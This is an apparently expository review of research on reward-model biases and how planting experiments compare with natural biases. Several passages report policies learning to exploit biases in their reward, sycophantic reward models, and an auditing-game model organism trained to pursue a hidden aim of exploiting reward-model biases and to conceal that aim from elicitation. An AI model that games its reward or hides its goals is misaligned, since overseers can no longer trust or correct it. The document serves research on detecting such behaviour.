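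A policy can also fail to learn a bias that is present in its reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted biases towards certain words, a format, a tone and self-praise directly in the language model that supplied the reward. For each bias, they trained a policy on two datasets. The policies learned to exploit the biases towards words and self-praise on both datasets, but showed no sign of exploiting the tone bias on one dataset or the format bias on the other. The researchers suspect that these behaviours were too rare in the policy's answers for training to discover them. Natural features such as lists, which policies already use often, should be easier to exploit than a rare planted marker.

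### Natural features go along with quality, and some deserve credit

Natural features often correlate with quality, so a weak reward model can give them some of the credit for it, as happened with the word "AI". Experiments that place a marker by coin flip remove that correlation, so they tend to understate the bias that a weak reward model would learn from natural data. To measure the effect, an experimenter could generate labels from quality alone and, in pairs where only one answer has the marker, put it on the better answer 50%, 60% or 70% of the time. If the reward bonus for the marker grows with that share and shrinks in larger reward models, the models are using the marker as a substitute for quality.

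Realistic markers can accidentally correlate with quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models rewrite answers to add a bias. In one case, a rewrite meant to make the rejected answer more attractive also improved its substance, making it better than the preferred answer. A checking step caught the error and discarded the pair. An experiment without such a check would have counted a correct preference for the rewritten answer as a bias.

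Raters may also have good reasons to like a feature. A meaningless sentence should earn no bonus, but the right bonus for a list depends on the prompt, and the right bonus for a hedge depends on whether the answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* proposes that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. No fixed bonus for hedging can produce that order, since hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

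This difference affects how we should judge a reward model more than it affects what the model learns. A bonus of 0.62 for a meaningless sentence is entirely bias, but the same bonus for lists may partly reflect real quality. Developers who treat the whole bonus for lists as bias can overcorrect. The newer reward models that penalised long correct answers had learned from data that their developers had curated to remove a preference for length.

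An experimenter could test whether a reward model extends a deserved preference to prompts where raters don't share it by planting a preference that depends on the prompt. Suppose the marked answer wins 80% of the time when the user asks for instructions and 50% of the time otherwise, with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. A reward model that learns the rule gives the marker 1.39 points on requests for instructions and nothing elsewhere. A model that ignores the prompt gives it 0.62 points everywhere, because the marked answer wins 65% of the time overall. The second result would mean that the preference had spread.

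### The pretrained model may already have a preference

A model's leanings from pretraining can add to a bias in the labels or work against it, so a planting experiment on one pretrained model could overestimate or underestimate the effect of the labels. Christian and colleagues, who measured how long such leanings last, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher.

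With 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed over the first few thousand steps, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. In runs on a different collection with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

Leanings on word choices like these are more likely to be inherited from the pretrained model, because ordinary preference pairs contain little information about them. A leaning towards lists would probably fade faster, since a large share of pairs has a list in only one answer. An experimenter could measure how much of the original leaning survives by planting three markers at the same rate, one that the pretrained model favours, one that it disfavours and one that it treats as neutral, and comparing their bonuses after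 training.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a case in which both the pretrained model and the training data affected which answers reward models favoured. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the models by training data. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also favoured Tulu's answers more than models trained on Skywork data did.

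### Four conclusions and the designs that support them

How much these differences matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

| Conclusion | Design that supports it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels can cause a bias like this one | Plant the bias and compare with an unmodified run | Good for bold text, lists and the word "AI" |
| This bias needed something in the labels | Take the bias out of the labels, retrain, and check that accuracy survives | Good for formats in one dataset, mixed for length |
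| Labels account for a given share of the bias | Cross several label sets with several pretrained models and compare score gaps | Little for surface features |
| Training strengthens the bias in the labels | Generate labels with a known bonus and compare the learned bonus with it | None that settles it |

A planting experiment is enough to show that labels can cause a bias, because that claim requires only that planted and natural biases be of roughly the same kind. To show that a particular natural bias would not have appeared without its labels, researchers have to work with the natural data. They then don't need to assume that planted biases resemble natural ones, but the result applies only to that dataset and pretrained model.

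Estimating a share takes more runs. Suppose a team trains reward models from pretrained models A and B, once on the original labels and once on labels with the preference for bold removed, and measures these bonuses for bold:

| Pretrained model | Original labels | Neutralised labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 |

The labels add 0.50 in both cases, so they account for 71% of the bias in the model built on A. But if that model had scored 0.90 on the original labels, the labels would have added 0.70 with A and 0.50 with B. Their effect would then depend on the starting model, and no single share would describe it.

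The sycophancy results in *One Bias After Another* come close to a natural version of this design. Three of the reward models came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but started from different pretrained models. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with wrong suggestions 31% of the time, compared with 24% for Qwen3 8B and 43% for the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, also built on Llama 3.1 8B but trained differently, agreed 58% of the time. Changing the training moved the rate by about 27 points, compared with seven for changing the model family at the same size. This suggests that training data matters more than the pretrained model for this bias, but the two pipelines differ in more than their labels, and the researchers chose the test questions separately for each reward model.

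Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found the opposite for a different set of biases. They trained two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and scored all twelve resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretrained starting point had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. On a −1 to 1 measure of how well the models form groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Both values are low, so even the stronger grouping was loose. The result doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because they learn from preferences and these language models learned from instructions. It does mean that a share measured for one bias is a poor guide to the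 share for another.

The claim that training strengthens a bias depends most on planted data, because natural data usually doesn't show how much the original raters liked a feature. Even Bharadwaj and colleagues could compare reward models only with newly recruited raters. With a planted bias, researchers know the bias in the labels and can compare the model with it exactly. But applying the result to natural biases assumes that planted biases fully resemble them, so all five differences between the two weaken the inference.

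### A preference that spread to biases nobody rewarded

The designs above treat each bias separately, but a preference for one feature may affect others. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tested a version of this at Anthropic in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer exploited more of these biases. A language model counted the exploited biases, so the training used no reward model.

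The researchers held out five of 51 biases from the preference pairs by filtering out examples in which one of the five appeared or could have appeared. After DPO, the model exploited both the rewarded and the held-out biases more often. When the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the rewarded biases more often but the held-out ones less often. They suspect their filter missed some answers in which a held-out bias could have appeared but didn't, and that imitating those answers taught the model to avoid the bias.

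The experiment shows that preference pairs can strengthen a habit they never reward. But the model had already read documents saying that reward models like the held-out features, and the experiment didn't include a DPO run on a model that hadn't read them. Without the documents, a preference for chocolate in recipes might not have spread to other features at all. In a further test, the prompt included a news article describing a new bias. The trained model was only slightly more likely to follow the bias when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

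Deleting every pair that contains a list removes direct evidence about lists, but training on the remaining labels could still produce a preference for lists indirectly, by rewarding habits that the pretrained model associates with them. A bias that survives deletion might therefore still come from the labels. In the one deletion experiment on formats, the preferences for bold text and lists fell to about 50%, so any indirect effect was too small to notice.

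### Why known answers are useful

Because experimenters know which biases they planted, they can test a method for finding or removing biases before anyone uses it on real data. They have this advantage whether or not the planted biases resemble natural ones.

Christian and colleagues needed a way to score how two language models differ in their preference for single words, and several formulas seemed plausible. They trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority and checked which formula best recovered them. The best one multiplies the difference in log-probability by the average of the two probabilities, so that words neither model would use don't dominate the ranking. They then used it to compare the real Llama and Gemma models, and "Freedom" and "Love" were among the words whose scores differed most.

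*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine descriptions of possible biases. The researchers planted some biases to measure what share of them the method could find. They couldn't measure this with natural biases because nobody has a complete list of those. On a leading public reward model, the method found a preference for redundant spacing and for answers with hallucinated content.

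In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues ran a similar test on three small datasets built from known rules. The first used rules on which language models have no strong preference, such as choosing cats over dogs. The second used rules that match their usual preferences, such as choosing truthful answers, and the third reversed the second's labels. A language model reproduced the neutral and reversed labels much better when given the rules that the method had extracted. It already agreed with most of the second set's labels, which left little room to improve, so that set couldn't show whether the method had found the rules. An experimenter who plants a bias that the pretrained model already has would face the same problem.

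The test supports the method as a way to describe labels, but it adds little to what is known about reward models, because the researchers used only 30 pairs per dataset and didn't study what a reward model learns from them. Findeis and colleagues caution that a rule can match the labels without having guided the raters, and that several sets of rules may fit equally well. Their measurements on real data are more useful here, because they give realistic values for a planted bias.

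A method that passes a planted test may still fail elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues replicated an earlier model, and both versions had a hidden aim of exploiting reward model biases. Two techniques tried to draw out that aim by sampling text outside the model's usual role as an assistant. They worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the earlier model, but almost never on the replication after it had learned to conceal the aim. If results differ this much between two planted models, they may differ as much between a planted model and a natural one. Planted tests are therefore best for ruling methods out, since a method that can't find a bias put there on purpose is unlikely to find a subtler one.

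### Designs that narrow the gap

An experimenter can make a planted bias more realistic by copying its strength from real labels. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the rule about numbered lists applies to 45.5% of pairs and matches the preferred answer in 62.3% of them. A team could plant a meaningless sentence at the same two rates, then compare its reward bonus with the bonus for lists in a reward model trained on the original data.

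Two versions of the planted data would be better than one, because nobody knows why the lists win. In one, the sentence is unrelated to quality and simulated raters like it. In the other, the raters ignore it, but it appears more often on the better answer. If the natural bonus for lists falls between the two results, labels with this imbalance are enough to explain it. If the bonus is larger than both results, the pretrained model or the ease of detecting lists may explain the rest.

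The same team could cross its label sets with several pretrained models. Three label sets (original, neutralised and planted), three pretrained models and three seeds require 27 runs. Using several seeds is worthwhile because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, although the average over seeds was more stable. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seed in their runs, so they couldn't measure this variation.

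Neither design uses the raters' own judgement. An experimenter can change that judgement by having two groups of people label the same pairs. One group might follow the original instructions, while the other is told to check the facts first and ignore formatting. Because the answers stay the same, any systematic difference between the two sets of labels comes from the raters and their instructions.

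Raters can change their preferences even when the instructions stay the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who picks a given answer with 80% probability each time would be expected to repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, and the answers concerned a chatbot's use of stored memories, so the rate may differ for other tasks. Still, a relabelling experiment needs a control group that repeats the task under the original instructions, because researchers could otherwise mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the new wording.

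*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several procedures for relabelling a set of human-verified pairs. The new labels matched the original ones between 76% and 93% of the time under the three procedures that involved people, and less often when language models labelled alone. People working without language model tools agreed with the original labels less often than a language model guided by human labels did. These figures measure overall agreement, so they don't indicate whether any procedure favoured longer or more heavily formatted answers. Finding out would require counting how often each feature won under each procedure and then training a reward model on each set of labels.

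If the new instructions made lists win less often and the reward model's bonus for lists fell by a matching amount, that part of the bias would probably have come from the raters' liking for lists. If the labels changed but the bonus didn't, the bias would more likely have come from the pretrained model or from the link between lists and better answers.
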